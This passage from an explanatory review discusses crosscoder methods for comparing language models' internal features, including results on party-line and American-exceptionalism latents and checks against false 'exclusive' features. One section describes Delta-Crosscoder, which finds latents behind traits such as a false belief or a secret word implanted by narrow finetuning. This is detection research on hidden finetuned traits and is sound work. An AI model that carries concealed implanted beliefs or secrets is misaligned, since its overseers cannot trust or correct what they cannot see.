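For real models, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then added the direction to both models' activations and had a third model judge how similarly the outputs changed. The DFC's exclusive latents more often had effects that did not transfer to the other model. The DFC explained the same share of variance as the standard crosscoder, 0.817, so the constraint did not measurably worsen reconstruction.

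Strengthening one latent exclusive to Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, made its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and reversing it made them more truthful. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B unexpectedly had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds. But most of the latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The Party latent appeared in all three runs with different seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two.

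In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense model with a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The two models were trained separately on the same text. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overstates what the models share. This does not follow, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the same concept can be represented by unrelated directions in each.

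Their final crosscoder, with BatchTopK and designated shared latents, found 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. But the relative lengths of the decoder vectors did not form three clear clusters, and the cutoffs were loose enough that a latent counted as exclusive even if its decoder vector in the other model was up to 60 per cent as long. The counts therefore show how many latents tend to favour one model, more than how many concepts the other model lacks.

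### Small changes and false differences

BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents is a weakness when finetuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studied models that had acquired one odd trait, such as a false belief or a secret word, from finetuning on narrow data. The trait affects few tokens and contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder uses its limited activations for what the models share. This fits the medical and reasoning comparisons above, where no latent passed the length cutoff.

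They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, h(finetuned) − h(base), and allowed only the non-shared latents to predict it. They then examined the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the finetuned model. In all ten models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, they found latents that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The method did better than approaches based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as simpler ones that analyse the activation difference without a dictionary.

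Other recent work has moved away from the length penalty. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) limits the number of active latents and forces 6 per cent of the dictionary to be shared. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for four language models, and all four use most of its latents about equally, whereas most latents in the baseline dictionaries belong almost entirely to one model in at least one pair. How much two models appear to share therefore depends heavily on how the dictionary is trained.

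*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, adds two checks. The first applies to latents that appear specific to one condition, such as a period or a language. If such a latent's direction also helps explain the other conditions, *ChronoLens* relabels the latent as shared. The second compares the crosscoder with a trained null crosscoder, because a crosscoder can produce apparently specific latents even when there is no systematic difference between conditions. If the two do not clearly differ in the number of specific latents and their relative lengths, *ChronoLens* treats conclusions based on the split between shared and specific latents as unsupported.
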